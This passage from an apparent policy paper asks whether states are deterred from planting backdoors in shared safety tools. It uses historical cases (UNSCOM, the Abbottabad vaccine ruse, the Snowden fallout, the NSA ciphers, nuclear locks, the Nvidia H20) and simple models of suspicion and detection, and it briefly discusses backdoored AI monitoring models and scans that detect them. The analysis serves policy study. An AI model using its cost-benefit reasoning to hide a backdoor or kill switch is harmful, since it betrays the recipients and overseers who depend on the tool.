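UNSCOM's leaders did know about a separate eavesdropping operation. In 1996 and 1997, inspectors carried commercial scanners that recorded the radio traffic of Saddam Hussein's security forces, and analysts in Britain, Israel and the United States interpreted the recordings (Lippman and Gellman, 1999, *U.S. Says It Collected Iraq Intelligence Via UNSCOM*). The purpose was to learn how Iraq hid its weapons from inspectors. But the same forces guarded the Iraqi leadership, so the recordings also helped the United States against the regime.

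### Iraq's accusations and the end of UNSCOM

Iraq had complained of spying long before any newspaper reported it. In June 1997 the deputy prime minister, Tariq Aziz, wrote to the UN that UNSCOM's facilities were "a cover" for studying how Iraq protected its leaders, according to the Iraq Inquiry, a British investigation of the 2003 war. In January 1998 Iraq blocked a team led by Scott Ritter, an American it considered a spy, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Iraq to Block U.S.-Led Arms Inspections*. Iraq counted nine Americans and five Britons among the team's 16 visiting members. Ekeus's successor, Richard Butler, replied that the full team had 44 people from 17 countries. The Security Council deplored Iraq's refusal, according to a press release from the United Nations (1998).

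Aziz was at least partly right, since both eavesdropping operations had begun by then. But Iraq had weapons programmes to hide and had denied for four years that it had a biological one, so it would probably have accused the inspectors of spying even if they had been innocent. A government that hears such a complaint cannot easily tell whether it is a real grievance or an excuse.

Inspections in Iraq ended before newspapers reported allegations of American eavesdropping. The chronology in the Arms Control Association's *Iraq* shows that Iraq suspended inspections on 5 August 1998 and banned the remaining monitoring on 31 October. It promised in November to cooperate again, but the inspectors left on 16 December, hours before American and British air strikes. Iraq then declared inspections over. On 6 January 1999, Gellman's *Annan Suspicious Of UNSCOM Role* reported that the UN secretary-general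 believed inspectors had helped the United States eavesdrop. American officials denied the same day that they had worked with UNSCOM to undermine the regime, but soon confirmed that they had installed equipment, at UNSCOM's request, to intercept coded radio messages. The article about the hidden antennas followed on 2 March. Asked about it, the State Department would neither confirm nor deny any spying.

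Exposure helped end UNSCOM, though it did not end the inspections. Butler announced in February that he would not seek another term, but he had already faced criticism in the Security Council before the spying reports, according to *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament* in Arms Control Today. In December 1999 the Council replaced UNSCOM with a new body, UNMOVIC. The decision reflected allegations that Western intelligence had used UNSCOM to spy on Iraq, according to *Development of UK strategy and options, September to November 2002*, a chapter of the Iraq Inquiry's report. Iraq rejected the new body and did not agree to let inspectors return until September 2002, when the United States was threatening to invade. The spying reports may have lengthened the delay, but Iraq's main demand was that the Council lift sanctions first, and China, France and Russia were already less willing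 to enforce inspections.

UNSCOM had relied mainly on staff whom governments lent and paid. Under the plan for UNMOVIC (United Nations, 2000), most of the staff would be UN employees, who may not take instructions from any government. Experts on a government's payroll would need the chairman's express approval. A panel that reported to the UN Security Council in March 1999 had also recommended that inspectors choose and buy their monitoring equipment independently and set specifications for all of it, even the power units. Intelligence agencies could still give the inspectors information, but would get none back.

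These rules would have made both eavesdropping operations harder. But by April 2000, about two-thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left, and the new body had to train replacements. Butler told associates that if the story was true, he and Ekeus had been "played for suckers". The accounts mention no penalty for the intelligence services, which had abandoned the hidden antennas before the inspectors left Iraq. State Department spokesman James Rubin said UNSCOM was a unique case and set no precedent for other arms control. A supplier caught with a backdoor could also limit the damage to its reputation by calling its case unique.

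### The vaccination drive in Abbottabad

By the summer of 2010, the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in the Pakistani city of Abbottabad. It recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, who began a hepatitis B vaccination drive there in March 2011. The CIA hoped to get DNA from children in the compound and compare it with DNA from bin Laden's late sister. The health workers Afridi hired did not know this. It is still unclear whether they got any samples. American forces killed bin Laden in May, and the Guardian revealed the ruse on 11 July.

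The Pakistani Taliban had claimed for years that vaccination was a foreign plot to sterilise Muslims. Now they also accused vaccinators of being spies, and could point to Afridi as proof. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann (*In Vaccines We Trust?*, 2021) used a household survey with records for 18,795 young children to measure how vaccination rates changed. They counted a child as vaccinated only if the interviewer saw the vaccination recorded on the child's card.

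Comparing rates before and after July 2011 would not be enough, because many other things changed in Pakistan at the time. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann therefore checked whether rates fell further in districts where Islamist parties had won more votes in 2008, since parents there were likelier to hear and believe the Taliban. In simplified form, their equation for a child born in month k in district j is

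Y = β(Post × I) + γₖ + γⱼ + other controls.

Y is 1 if the child has had the vaccine and 0 if not. Post is 1 for children born after the exposure and 0 for those old enough that their parents had probably already decided. I is Islamist support in the district, in standard deviations. γₖ accounts for whatever affected all children born in the same month, and γⱼ for lasting differences between districts. β is the extra change in vaccination for each standard deviation of Islamist support.

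If one district was one standard deviation above another in Islamist support, its polio vaccination rate fell by 5.8 percentage points more (β = −0.058), when the average rate was 42%. The figure was 5.4 points for measles and for the combined vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus. These are declines of 12% to 20% relative to the average rates. The journal version (2022) puts the decline at 23% to 39% in districts near the top of the range of Islamist support, compared with districts near the bottom.

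Vaccination rates for polio and the combined vaccine fell further among girls than boys, which fits the rumour about sterilisation. Vaccination drives were no less frequent in the districts with the steepest falls, so parents' refusal is the likelier cause. Parents there also took sick children to trained medical workers less often. Each standard deviation increase in Islamist support was associated with about 0.8 more polio cases per district per year, almost doubling the average, but this estimate uses only four years of data.

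The study compares districts, so it does not measure how far vaccination fell in Pakistan as a whole. It leaves out the tribal areas along the Afghan border, where militants blocked many vaccination drives. It also cannot fully separate the effect of the ruse from that of the propaganda. Rates fell most where people distrusted the mainstream media and relied on religious leaders or word of mouth, which suggests that the propaganda caused much of the decline. The harm from discovery therefore depends partly on whether somebody has a motive to exploit it. If a recipient found a backdoor in its drone monitor, officials who had always opposed cooperation would try to make every other shared tool look suspect.

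The damage was smaller among children born after mid-2012, perhaps because vaccinators had begun to enlist religious leaders who endorsed the vaccines.

Health workers suffered more. Militants killed about seventy of them in a campaign starting in July 2012. A CIA spokesperson later pointed out, in emails the agency released as *CIA Vaccinations* (2014), that militants in Pakistan had attacked aid workers for years before the raid. This is a fair objection to blaming every death on the ruse, but the earlier attacks also gave the agency a reason not to lend the militants credibility. Afridi went to prison with a 33-year sentence. Pakistan also ordered Save the Children's foreign staff to leave because it linked the charity to Afridi, which the charity denied.

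### The pledge of 2014

In January 2013 the deans of twelve American schools of public health wrote to President Barack Obama in protest. They compared the ruse to the CIA's early infiltration of the Peace Corps, the American volunteer programme, according to KCUR (2014). They argued that in both cases the practice had to stop to protect the volunteers and keep their access to people in need.

In August 2013 the CIA's director, John Brennan, changed the agency's policy so that it would make "no operational use of vaccination programs" anywhere in the world, including their workers, and would not seek or exploit genetic material from them. The White House did not tell the deans until 16 May 2014, almost three years after the exposure. The CIA said it had publicised the policy to remove an excuse for attacks on vaccinators.

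The pledge shows that exposure can change what an agency does later, even if the risk of exposure did not stop it beforehand. The agency gave up little, though, because the ruse may never have produced any DNA and the pledge does not mention clinics, food aid or weapons inspections. Outsiders cannot check that the CIA is keeping the pledge, and a later director could withdraw it. Still, breaking a public promise would make a second exposure more embarrassing than the first, which gives anyone at the CIA who wants to try again more reason to fear discovery.

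### Losses after the Snowden disclosures

The largest claims about the cost of exposure concern American technology companies after Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013. Many of the well-known figures are forecasts. In August 2013 Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank with funding from technology companies, predicted that American cloud computing providers would lose $21.5 billion to $35 billion over three years. For the lower figure he assumed they would lose 10% of the foreign market to competitors, and for the higher one 20%.

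Castro drew on a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, in which 10% of respondents outside the United States said they had cancelled a project with an American provider. Surveys like this, taken a few weeks into a scandal, record intentions and first reactions. James Staten, an analyst at Forrester, which sells market research to technology buyers and sellers, thought Castro's figure was too low. He suggested that the loss could reach $180 billion by 2016, counting American customers and foreign providers as well. In 2015 Forrester cut its estimate to about $47 billion.

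Some particular losses are easier to document, but it is harder to prove why they happened:

- In late 2013, the network equipment maker Cisco reported that quarterly orders had fallen 18% in China, 25% in Brazil and 30% in Russia. Its executives said that the disclosures had made some customers hesitate, but those economies were also slowing, and a company with a bad quarter has reason to welcome an outside explanation.
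- In December 2013 Brazil chose Swedish fighter jets over Boeing's for a contract worth about $4.5 billion. An unnamed Brazilian official told Reuters that the NSA had ruined Boeing's chances. Officially, Brazil cited cost, performance and the transfer of technology.
- In June 2014 Germany said it would end a government contract with the American telephone company Verizon, and cited the disclosures among its reasons.
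- By late 2014 China had removed all of Cisco's products from a central government purchasing list that had included 60 of them two years earlier. China also wanted to promote its own manufacturers, and the scandal gave it a respectable reason.

The clearest damage came through the courts. Max Schrems, an Austrian law student, argued that the disclosures proved American law did not protect Europeans' data. In 2015 the European Union's highest court struck down the Safe Harbor agreement, which more than 4,000 companies used to move personal data to the United States. In 2020 it struck down the replacement too, so companies had to rewrite contracts seven years after the first newspaper articles.

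Even so, no collapse followed. Revenue at Amazon's cloud business, the largest in the world, grew from about $3 billion in 2013 to about $12 billion in 2016. It might have grown faster without Snowden's disclosures, and the total includes US sales, so this does not prove that the forecasts were wrong. But it is evidence against predictions of ruin such as the one Huawei's spokesman made about his own company. A customer that distrusts its supplier still has to find another that is as good and more trustworthy.

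Companies also had an interest in large estimates of lost sales. Eight of them, including Google, Apple and Microsoft, were lobbying to restrict surveillance, and the losses supported their case. Their European competitors had as much reason to encourage distrust of them. Any lost sales fell on the companies, not the NSA. The NSA did lose its bulk collection of Americans' telephone records, which Congress ended in 2015 after an oversight board had found it of little use against terrorism.

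The closest case to a backdoored tool is the one Cisco complained about in May 2014. Newly published documents and photographs showed NSA staff intercepting American network equipment on its way to foreign customers and installing implants in it. Cisco had taken no part in the decision and could object only afterwards. Its chief executive, John Chambers, wrote to Obama that such practices would destroy confidence in the industry, and asked for rules.

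### Making agencies count other people's losses

An agency that bears a small share of the loss will accept backdoors that harm the state as a whole, as the earlier cost-share formula shows. For software flaws, the US government partly addresses this problem through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, which decides whether to tell a manufacturer about a flaw so that it can be repaired, or keep the flaw secret for use in spying or attack. The process dates from about 2010. The White House revived it in 2014, after the Snowden disclosures, and published its charter in November 2017.

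Under the charter, an agency that finds a previously unknown flaw submits it to a secretariat at the NSA, which notifies the other agencies. Any agency with an interest in the flaw can argue for disclosure or secrecy. An interagency board then tries to reach a consensus, and votes if it cannot. The board includes the CIA and the Defense Department, but also the departments of State, Commerce, Treasury, Energy and Homeland Security. An agency that loses can appeal to more senior officials. If the board keeps a flaw secret, it must review the decision every year.

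The board must also consider what would happen if people learned that the government had known about the flaw, including the risk to its relations with industry and other countries. In effect, the board must estimate C. Departments that would have to deal with angry companies and allies also have votes on the board, so the officials deciding would bear more of the loss.

The process has serious gaps. Agencies can keep some flaws out of the normal review if agreements with foreign partners or contractors restrict what they may share. A president can change the charter without Congress's approval, and a bill to write the process into law failed. The first public figures, for 2023, show that the government disclosed 39 flaws that year, but not how many it kept. The NSA had said in 2015 that it disclosed 91% of the flaws that passed through its internal review. That figure is hard to judge without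 knowing how severe the remaining 9% were, or how long the agency had used the others before disclosing them.

EternalBlue, an NSA tool for breaking into Windows computers, shows how a flaw that an agency keeps secret can harm outsiders. The NSA used it for more than five years, according to the Washington Post. It warned Microsoft only after losing control of the tool, and Microsoft released a fix in March 2017. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the tool in April, and in May the WannaCry attack used it to spread to computers that lacked the fix. The attack hit British hospitals, which had no representative on the American board. It disrupted about a third of the National Health Service's trusts in England and led them to cancel thousands of appointments.

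For safety tools, the biggest limitation is that the process covers only flaws the government finds, and a backdoor is a flaw it plants. American law on covert action, meaning secret activity to influence conditions abroad, might apply instead. It requires a written finding by the president and notice to the congressional intelligence committees, but it exempts traditional military activities and activities whose main purpose is to gather intelligence. A kill switch in a rival's drone monitor might therefore need the president's signature while a spying backdoor in the same monitor would not, even though discovery of either could end the cooperation.

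A government could apply the same idea to safety tools by requiring the officials who negotiate the transfer to approve any hidden feature, because they would consider the possible loss of the agreement. The intelligence service would object, correctly, that each extra person who knows about the backdoor might leak it, and it would probably seek an exemption for that reason.

### Whether the risk of exposure deters covert action

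Historical cases can show that officials risked exposure, but they seldom show how many others were deterred by that risk. The political scientists Michael Joseph and Michael Poznansky looked for a deterrent effect in a 2018 article, *Media Technology, Covert Action, and the Politics of Exposure*. They reasoned that a secret intervention is harder to hide in a country with dense communications networks, because witnesses can spread the news. If leaders fear exposure, they should intervene covertly less often in such countries. They found this pattern in data on past American interventions.

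This is some of the best evidence that the chance of discovery affects decisions, since it includes operations that never took place. It is a limited guide to safety tools, because arming rebels involves many more witnesses than altering a program. Countries with dense networks also tend to be richer and better governed, which makes them harder to destabilise, and statistical controls may not remove all of that difference. The data cover only the covert operations that historians know about, and a dense network may have exposed some that would otherwise be missing, but that bias would weaken the pattern rather than produce it.

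Other research suggests that leaders fear exposure less than one might expect. Rory Cormac and Richard Aldrich argued in *Grey Is the New Black*, also from 2018, that many covert actions are open secrets. Leaders often go ahead knowing that their denials will convince few people, and sometimes they want the target to guess who was responsible.

The victim may also keep the secret. Austin Carson's *Secret Wars*, published the same year, describes how American leaders knew that Soviet pilots were flying against them in the Korean War but did not say so publicly because they feared the public would demand a wider war. A recipient that found a backdoor in its nuclear locks might hide it for the same reason, or because it did not want to admit that its weapons had been vulnerable. The supplier would then lose its access and perhaps the agreement, but not its sales to third countries.

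### Whether a bad reputation carries over

Much of the harm to a state caught backdooring a shared safety tool is supposed to come from lost trust in its other dealings. Political scientists disagree about how much a state's reputation in one dispute carries over to the next, but most of their evidence is about resolve, meaning willingness to fight, rather than honesty.

Daryl Press argued in *Calculating Credibility* (2005) that leaders judge a threat by the other side's present power and interests, and give little weight to whether it kept its word before. He studied records of decisions in crises such as those over Berlin and Cuba. Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo disagreed in *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), finding that countries that had backed down in earlier disputes were more likely to face new challenges. Anne Sartori's *Deterrence by Diplomacy* (2005) is more relevant to backdoors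 because it concerns honesty. It argues that a state caught bluffing has more trouble for a while convincing others of its threats, which gives states a reason to tell the truth most of the time.

George Downs and Michael Jones took a middle position in a 2002 article on international law, arguing that a state has several reputations. Breaking a trade agreement, for example, may do little harm to its standing as a military ally, because other governments ask whether the same motives apply there. On this view, a backdoor in a drone monitor would damage trust in the supplier's other military tools, and perhaps in its AI models, but would barely affect trust in its wheat exports.

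A rival in particular might learn little from discovering a backdoor. Jonathan Mercer argued in *Reputation and International Politics* (1996) that people explain an adversary's bad behaviour by its character and its good behaviour by its circumstances. A government that already thinks its rival is treacherous is therefore not surprised to find a backdoor. Suppose an ally thinks there is a 10% chance that a supplier would backdoor a tool, and a rival thinks there is an 80% chance. A conclusive discovery would raise both estimates to 100%, an increase of 90 points for the ally and 20 for the rival. Most of the reputational loss may therefore come from countries that were not the target.

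A supplier with many trusting customers therefore has more to lose than one that everybody already suspects. But the rival may have accepted the monitor only because it still saw a 20% chance that the tool had no backdoor. If so, a small fall in trust could end the exchange.

### Spying and sabotage

Governments expect one another to spy, and their anger often fades. Brazil's president, Dilma Rousseff, postponed a state visit to Washington in 2013 over NSA surveillance, but went in June 2015. Germany's chancellor, Angela Merkel, protested publicly after learning that the NSA had apparently monitored her telephone. Germany expelled the senior American intelligence officer in Berlin in 2014, but its prosecutors closed their investigation of the monitoring a year later for lack of evidence that would stand up in court, and the two countries' services kept working together. Two years of strained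 relations with a friendly government is harmful, but many intelligence services would accept it for access to a head of government.

The reply is that a hidden defect in a safety device would be different, because it would endanger lives and abuse an offer of help. States already draw something like this distinction. In 2015 a UN group of experts from 20 countries, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed on voluntary norms for states. Under these norms, states should not attack the emergency teams that respond to computer incidents, and should seek to prevent the use of "harmful hidden functions" in technology. The deans who sought the vaccination pledge made a similar distinction when they asked the CIA to stop using vaccination programs in its operations but did not ask it to stop looking for terrorists.

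States' responses to an attack on a safety device are less reassuring for the argument. In 2017, malware called Triton, which Banerjee and Aarne cite as a precedent for sabotaging AI, infected the emergency shutdown system of a Saudi petrochemical plant, which is supposed to halt the plant before a fire or a toxic leak. The attackers accidentally triggered a shutdown, and investigators found the malware. In October 2020 the US Treasury sanctioned the Russian government research institute that it held responsible, and in 2022 American prosecutors announced charges against one employee. Saudi Arabia continued to coordinate its oil production with Russia.

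Nobody died in the Triton attack, and it broke no particular trust because Russia had not supplied the plant's shutdown system or promised to keep it safe. A kill switch in a nuclear lock would threaten the recipient's ability to retaliate, which matters far more to a government than one petrochemical plant, so it would probably provoke a much stronger reaction. But no state has yet been caught doing this to a rival it had offered to help, so an official who wanted to install the switch could point to Triton and argue that the likely penalty was a few sanctions imposed three years later.

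## How suspicion without proof blocks cooperation

A supplier that fears discovery may leave the backdoor out, but the recipient still has to decide whether to believe that it did. Say that an honest safety tool is worth S to the recipient, that a backdoored one would cost it L, and that the recipient puts the probability of a backdoor at q. Accepting the tool is then worth (1 − q)S − qL on average, so it pays only if

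q < S/(S + L).

For a lock on a nuclear warhead, L may be many times S. The lock prevents a theft or an unauthorised launch that would probably never have happened, while a kill switch inside it could leave the country unable to retaliate. If S = 1 and L = 50, the threshold is 1/51, or about 2%, so even a recipient that is 97% sure the lock has no kill switch should turn it down.

The threshold falls further if the recipient has an alternative. If its own engineers could build a cruder lock worth 0.8, the foreign lock adds only 0.2, and the recipient should accept it only if q is below 0.2/51, or 0.4%. The threshold is much higher for written procedures. If misleading procedures would harm the recipient no more than good ones would help it, they are worth accepting unless they are more likely than not to be misleading.

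Inspection may not lower suspicion enough. In the earlier example, a clean scan of a monitoring model lowered suspicion from 20% to 3%, which is still too high for a tool with a 2% threshold. The scan catches 88% of backdoors and would have to catch more than 92%. It may be easier to reduce L, for instance by letting the monitor raise an alarm but not land the drones. At L = 10 the threshold is 9%, so the same clean scan would bring suspicion below it.

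### What the recipient cannot see

A supplier gains from a spying backdoor when v > hC, but the recipient doesn't know what a year's intelligence is worth to its rival (v) or how much its rival would lose by being caught (C). The recipient may have a fair idea of how good its own engineers are, but deterrence depends on the supplier's estimate of the yearly chance of discovery (h). If the engineers have a 10% chance of finding a backdoor each year but the supplier thinks the chance is 2%, the supplier is deterred only as much as a 2% chance would deter it.

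A recipient may have to refuse even if it knows most of this. Suppose it and the supplier both know that h is 10% and C is 20, so the supplier gains from a backdoor only if v is above 2. The recipient thinks v is probably about 1, but sees a 5% chance that the supplier is preparing for war and values the intelligence at 3. There is then a 95% chance that fear of discovery would deter the supplier, but the recipient should still refuse, because the 5% risk of a backdoor is more than the 2% it can accept.

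The offer to share a tool can also be evidence that it has a backdoor. A supplier with a backdoor gains both intelligence and a safer rival, so it has more reason to share than an honest one. Suppose suppliers with a backdoor always make the offer and honest ones make it half the time. A recipient who had put the chance of a backdoor at 5% should then raise that estimate to nearly 10% after receiving an offer. If the supplier presses a reluctant recipient to accept, the estimate may rise further.

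### When suspicion makes a backdoor more attractive

General suspicion can make a supplier more likely to cheat, because it has less trust left to lose. For example, a supplier might lose 5 if its backdoor is discovered, because the tool's safety benefit ends, plus up to 20 in lost trust elsewhere. It could lose the full 20 if other governments trust it completely, but only about 10 if they think it 50% likely to be cheating. If the backdoor is worth 1 a year (v = 1) and the yearly chance of discovery is 5% (h = 5%), the trusted supplier expects to lose 1.25 a year and leaves the backdoor out, while the suspected one expects to lose 0.75 and puts it in. With these numbers, a supplier gains from cheating once suspicion rises above 25%.

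But suspicious customers may inspect more carefully. If 50% suspicion leads them to double the yearly chance of discovery to 10%, the suspected supplier expects to lose 1.5 from a backdoor and is honest again. If a recipient refuses the tool, the supplier has nothing to backdoor. So the feedback is most dangerous when customers are suspicious but keep using the product without inspecting it closely, which is roughly how Crypto AG's customers behaved.

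### Two ciphers from the NSA

The release of two new sets of ciphers tested the NSA's reputation soon after the Snowden disclosures. The agency released Simon and Speck, two families of ciphers for small, cheap devices such as sensors, in June 2013, the same month newspapers began publishing Snowden's documents. Both scramble data in fixed-size blocks by repeating a simple step, called a round, many times. Simon is meant for hardware and Speck for software. In October 2014, an International Organization for Standardization (ISO) expert committee took up a proposal to add them to its standard for lightweight cryptography.

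ISO approval has commercial value because world trade rules make it harder for a country to shut out a product that follows an international standard. Ashur and Luykx give this as a reason to go to ISO in *An Account of the ISO/IEC Standardization of Simon and Speck*. Both took part in the committee's debates and criticize the NSA's conduct there, so they give one side's account, though the votes and the official reasons are on record.

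Four countries answered the first call for comments. The United States and Russia supported the ciphers, and Germany and Norway opposed them. Russia's support suggests it was not very worried about an American backdoor, but Russia has its own ciphers and did not have to use these.

Distrust was strongest among American allies. Dual EC, the backdoored random number generator, had also been an ISO standard, and delegates remembered that the NSA had promoted it. Drawing on interviews and leaked emails, Menn (2017) reported in the Reuters article *Distrustful U.S. allies force spy agency to back down in encryption fight* that more than a dozen experts feared the NSA wanted Simon and Speck adopted because it knew how to break them. "I don't trust the designers," said Orr Dunkelman, an Israeli delegate. Opponents also had objections that did not depend on the NSA's motives: the designers had published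 no peer-reviewed paper, industry had not adopted the ciphers or shown much need for them, and academics had made some progress in attacking them.

At a meeting in Jaipur in October 2015, NSA officials questioned their critics' expertise. One of the designers argued that explaining the design was not their job. Participants recall that the head of the American delegation called Dual EC the elephant in the room and said that the agency had apologised and it was time to move on. Afterwards a German delegate, Christian Wenzel-Benner, emailed dozens of cryptographers to say that all seven German experts were "very concerned".

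The critics most wanted a design rationale, a document in which the designers list the attacks they tried and explain how they chose the number of rounds. More rounds make a cipher safer but slower. Without the rationale, outsiders could not tell whether the NSA had stopped at a given number to save battery power or because one more round would have defeated an attack only the agency knew about.

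In 2017, the NSA produced a 22-page document on its Simon and Speck ciphers. It listed their safety margin, meaning the share of rounds beyond the reach of known attacks, as about 30% on average and over 25% in every version. Committee members recalculated the margin from figures in the same document and got 12.5% to 27.8% for all but one version of Simon, and at most 18.2% for Speck. The designers replied that one of their figures had been deliberately cautious, and they halved it.

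Delegates then asked whether the NSA, when it released the ciphers, already knew all the attacks that academics later published, and whether it knew any others. The NSA's representatives would not answer. A guilty agency would refuse, but an honest one might too, because answering would reveal to every foreign government how far ahead American codebreakers were. This makes it hard for an agency that both makes and breaks ciphers to prove its innocence.

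The NSA told Reuters that it had built the ciphers to protect government equipment that lacked processing power, and that it hoped an ISO standard would persuade its commercial suppliers to use them. When asked whether the agency could break them, its officials replied, "We firmly believe they are secure." Curtis Dukes, a former head of the agency's defensive division, told Reuters that his unit had not developed the ciphers and that there were legitimate questions about whether anybody needed them.

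In the first ballot, 15 countries voted in favour and 8 against, one vote short of the required two-thirds, and 26 abstained. The NSA then gave up every version with blocks shorter than 128 bits, and a second ballot passed by 15 to 7. But opponents kept objecting, ISO's rules call for consensus, and a third ballot fell short at 14 to 8. In April 2018, three and a half years after the proposal, delegates from 16 countries met in Wuhan. Eight countries voted to cancel the project, four voted to continue, and four abstained.

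Nobody had demonstrated a backdoor, and the committee did not allege one. According to Ashur and Luykx, its decision was "not a statement about the security or the quality of the algorithms". Chris Mitchell, a British delegate, had supported the ciphers because nobody had broken them, but Menn quotes him as saying that trust in American officials on standards bodies was "now non-existent". The cryptographer Bruce Schneier wrote in *ISO Rejects NSA Encryption Algorithms* (2017) that he did not trust the NSA either, but in *Two NSA Algorithms Rejected by the ISO* (2018) he doubted that these ciphers had a backdoor. They leave little room for one. Simon combines bits with a few elementary operations, such as AND and XOR, whereas Dual EC depended on two unexplained points on a curve.

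Suspicion was only part of the reason Simon and Speck were rejected. Most countries that took a side in the ballots voted yes, and another ISO committee, which deals with radio tags, adopted both ciphers later in 2018. The delegates in Wuhan also had an alternative in the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), which the United States had chosen in an open competition and which already suited most devices. The new ciphers offered only a small gain over AES, so a small suspicion was enough to reject them. The NSA might have answered the doubts about its ciphers, but its refusal to explain itself turned them into settled opposition.

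### An earlier cipher that proved half honest

The NSA aroused similar suspicions in the 1970s over the Data Encryption Standard (DES), but the cipher came into wide use anyway. IBM designed DES with advice from the NSA, and the US National Bureau of Standards adopted it in 1977. Critics disliked that nobody would explain its S-boxes, the tables of numbers it relied on, and some thought the NSA had hidden a weakness in them. They also thought its 56-bit key was too short. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman, two cryptographers at Stanford, estimated in 1977 that a $20 million machine could try every key in about a day.

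The S-boxes turned out to be good. Around 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a powerful method of attack, differential cryptanalysis, and found that DES resisted it surprisingly well. Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, explained why in 1994. His team had known about the attack in 1974 and had chosen the S-boxes to withstand it. They kept quiet at the NSA's request, because publishing their reasons would have revealed the attack. According to a declassified internal NSA history, the agency helped to strengthen the S-boxes but also tried to get the key cut to 48 bits.

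Critics of the DES encryption standard were wrong about the part of its design that looked suspicious, but they were right that its key was too short. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a DES key in under three days. The short key wasn't a backdoor, though, because its length was public, and users who worried about it could encrypt their data three times with different keys.

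Banks in the 1970s had far more to gain from DES than device makers had from Simon and Speck, because no other public standard was of comparable quality. That probably explains more of the difference in how the ciphers were received than any change in how much people trusted the NSA. DES also shows that an honest supplier may wait many years to be vindicated. Coppersmith's explanation came 17 years after the standard, too late to help anyone deciding whether to adopt it.

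### Nuclear locks as ideas and as devices

A recipient could use the idea of a nuclear lock without trusting the United States. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, publicly described American safeguards against unauthorised use. If his speech had been misleading, Soviet engineers would have wasted some work, whereas a doctored lock could have left their country without its deterrent.

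Ding compares this case with three later ones. The United States withheld more complex safety technology from China in the 1990s and from Pakistan between 1998 and 2003, but shared it with Russia between 1994 and 2007. Officials told Ding that potential recipients feared backdoors, but his main explanation is the technology itself. Modern safety devices are so tied to a warhead's design that experts on both sides have to work closely together to transfer them, which they will do only if they trust one another not to pry. American and Russian weapons scientists had built that trust through joint work on securing nuclear material after the Soviet Union collapsed.

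The interviews are useful but limited evidence, because the American officials were describing other governments' fears. It is also more comfortable for officials to remember that the other side would have refused than that their own side never made an offer.

In China's case, the surviving record suggests that the obstacle was the supplier, the United States. According to Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, the former Los Alamos director Harold Agnew visited China's nuclear test site in the early 1980s and returned with a Chinese request for help with PALs. The US Department of Energy refused, citing the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Agnew thought very short-sighted. Hecker, who ran Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, also mentions later Chinese overtures about the safety and security of nuclear weapons. Fear of backdoors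 evidently did not stop China from asking for help with PALs, though it may have wanted to learn the technique and build its own.

Suspicion was one of several obstacles to sharing PALs with Pakistan. Washington debated the transfer after Pakistan's nuclear tests in 1998 and again after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Pakistani officials suspected that an American lock would contain a secret "kill switch", according to a New York Times report quoted in *No PALs For Paks* (Lewis 2007). But the State Department had concluded that the transfer would break the Non-Proliferation Treaty and American law, and other American officials feared it would teach Pakistan too much about American weapons. So Pakistan might not have received PALs even if it had fully trusted Washington. It did accept other American help with nuclear security, including helicopters and night-vision goggles, which could do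 it much less harm than a lock in a warhead.

### Intelligence officers at China's weapons sites

China once knowingly let American intelligence specialists into its nuclear weapons complex. In June 1990, five Americans visited the Lop Nur test site and several weapons laboratories. Hecker writes that only two of them, John and Adele Hopkins, were full-fledged weapons scientists from Los Alamos. The other three knew about nuclear weapons but worked in foreign intelligence analysis, and the Chinese hosts knew it. Over the years such visitors saw nearly all of China's nuclear weapons facilities, according to The Foreign Service Journal (2026).

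The exchanges continued through most of the 1990s. Wu Riqiang, a Chinese arms control scholar, writes in a book from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace that China was well aware the visits would give the United States intelligence. He attributes China's openness despite this to a relatively high level of mutual trust.

China may also have had more practical motives. *Inside China's dangerous nuclear game*, published by Engelsberg Ideas, reports that Danny Stillman, one of the three intelligence specialists, concluded that his hosts wanted to deter the United States by showing what they had, to extract knowledge from their visitors, and to serve China's wider diplomacy. If so, China benefited from letting the Americans collect some of their intelligence.

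The hosts could also limit the damage. They chose what to show, and the visitors went home without leaving a device inside a warhead. Possible damage was also limited in the civilian exchanges that began in 1984, when American laboratories taught Chinese specialists to measure and account for nuclear material. Five of the specialists had completed long stays in the United States by July 1994, and they took home skills for building China's own system. When L is small, even near-certainty about spying need not block cooperation. A recipient that is sure about the spying can plan for it, which is easier than coping with a 3% chance of a kill switch.

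American suspicion ended the exchanges. In 1999 the Cox Report, a congressional investigation, accused China of stealing warhead designs. China called the charge groundless, and the laboratories suspended contact. Wu writes that American attempts to restore it failed. Hecker, too, rejects the common American view that China built its arsenal mainly by theft. Evidently, a supplier's fear of losing secrets can stop cooperation even when the recipient's fear of spying has not.

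### Nvidia and the alleged chip backdoors

On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia to explain supposed backdoors in its H20 AI chips that could track the chips or turn them off. Nvidia had designed the H20 to comply with American export rules. The company's spokesperson replied that its chips had no backdoors that would give anyone "a remote way to access or control them" (Tang, 2025, *China summons Nvidia over 'backdoor safety risks' in H20 chips*).

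The regulator argued from motive and opportunity in its notice. According to the translation in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks*, it said that American lawmakers had called for tracking features in exported chips, and that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technologies were already mature. Neither claim shows that an H20 contained such a feature, but the lawmakers' plan was real. Quartz's *China questions Nvidia over fears of security risks with its H20 chip* explains that the Chip Security Act, which members of both houses of Congress had introduced in May, would require location tracking in chips under export restrictions. A disclosed tracker isn't a backdoor, but a government whose rival is debating mandatory trackers may reasonably wonder whether the chips it imports contain undisclosed ones.

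The timing suggests other motives. *For Nvidia* (Chen, 2025) notes that the summons came days after trade talks in Stockholm and two weeks after Washington lifted its April ban on H20 sales. China had allowed the chip since late 2023. The US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had also just said on television that the aim of selling it was to keep China "addicted" to American technology. Chinese officials therefore had reason to dislike the H20 even if it had no backdoor.

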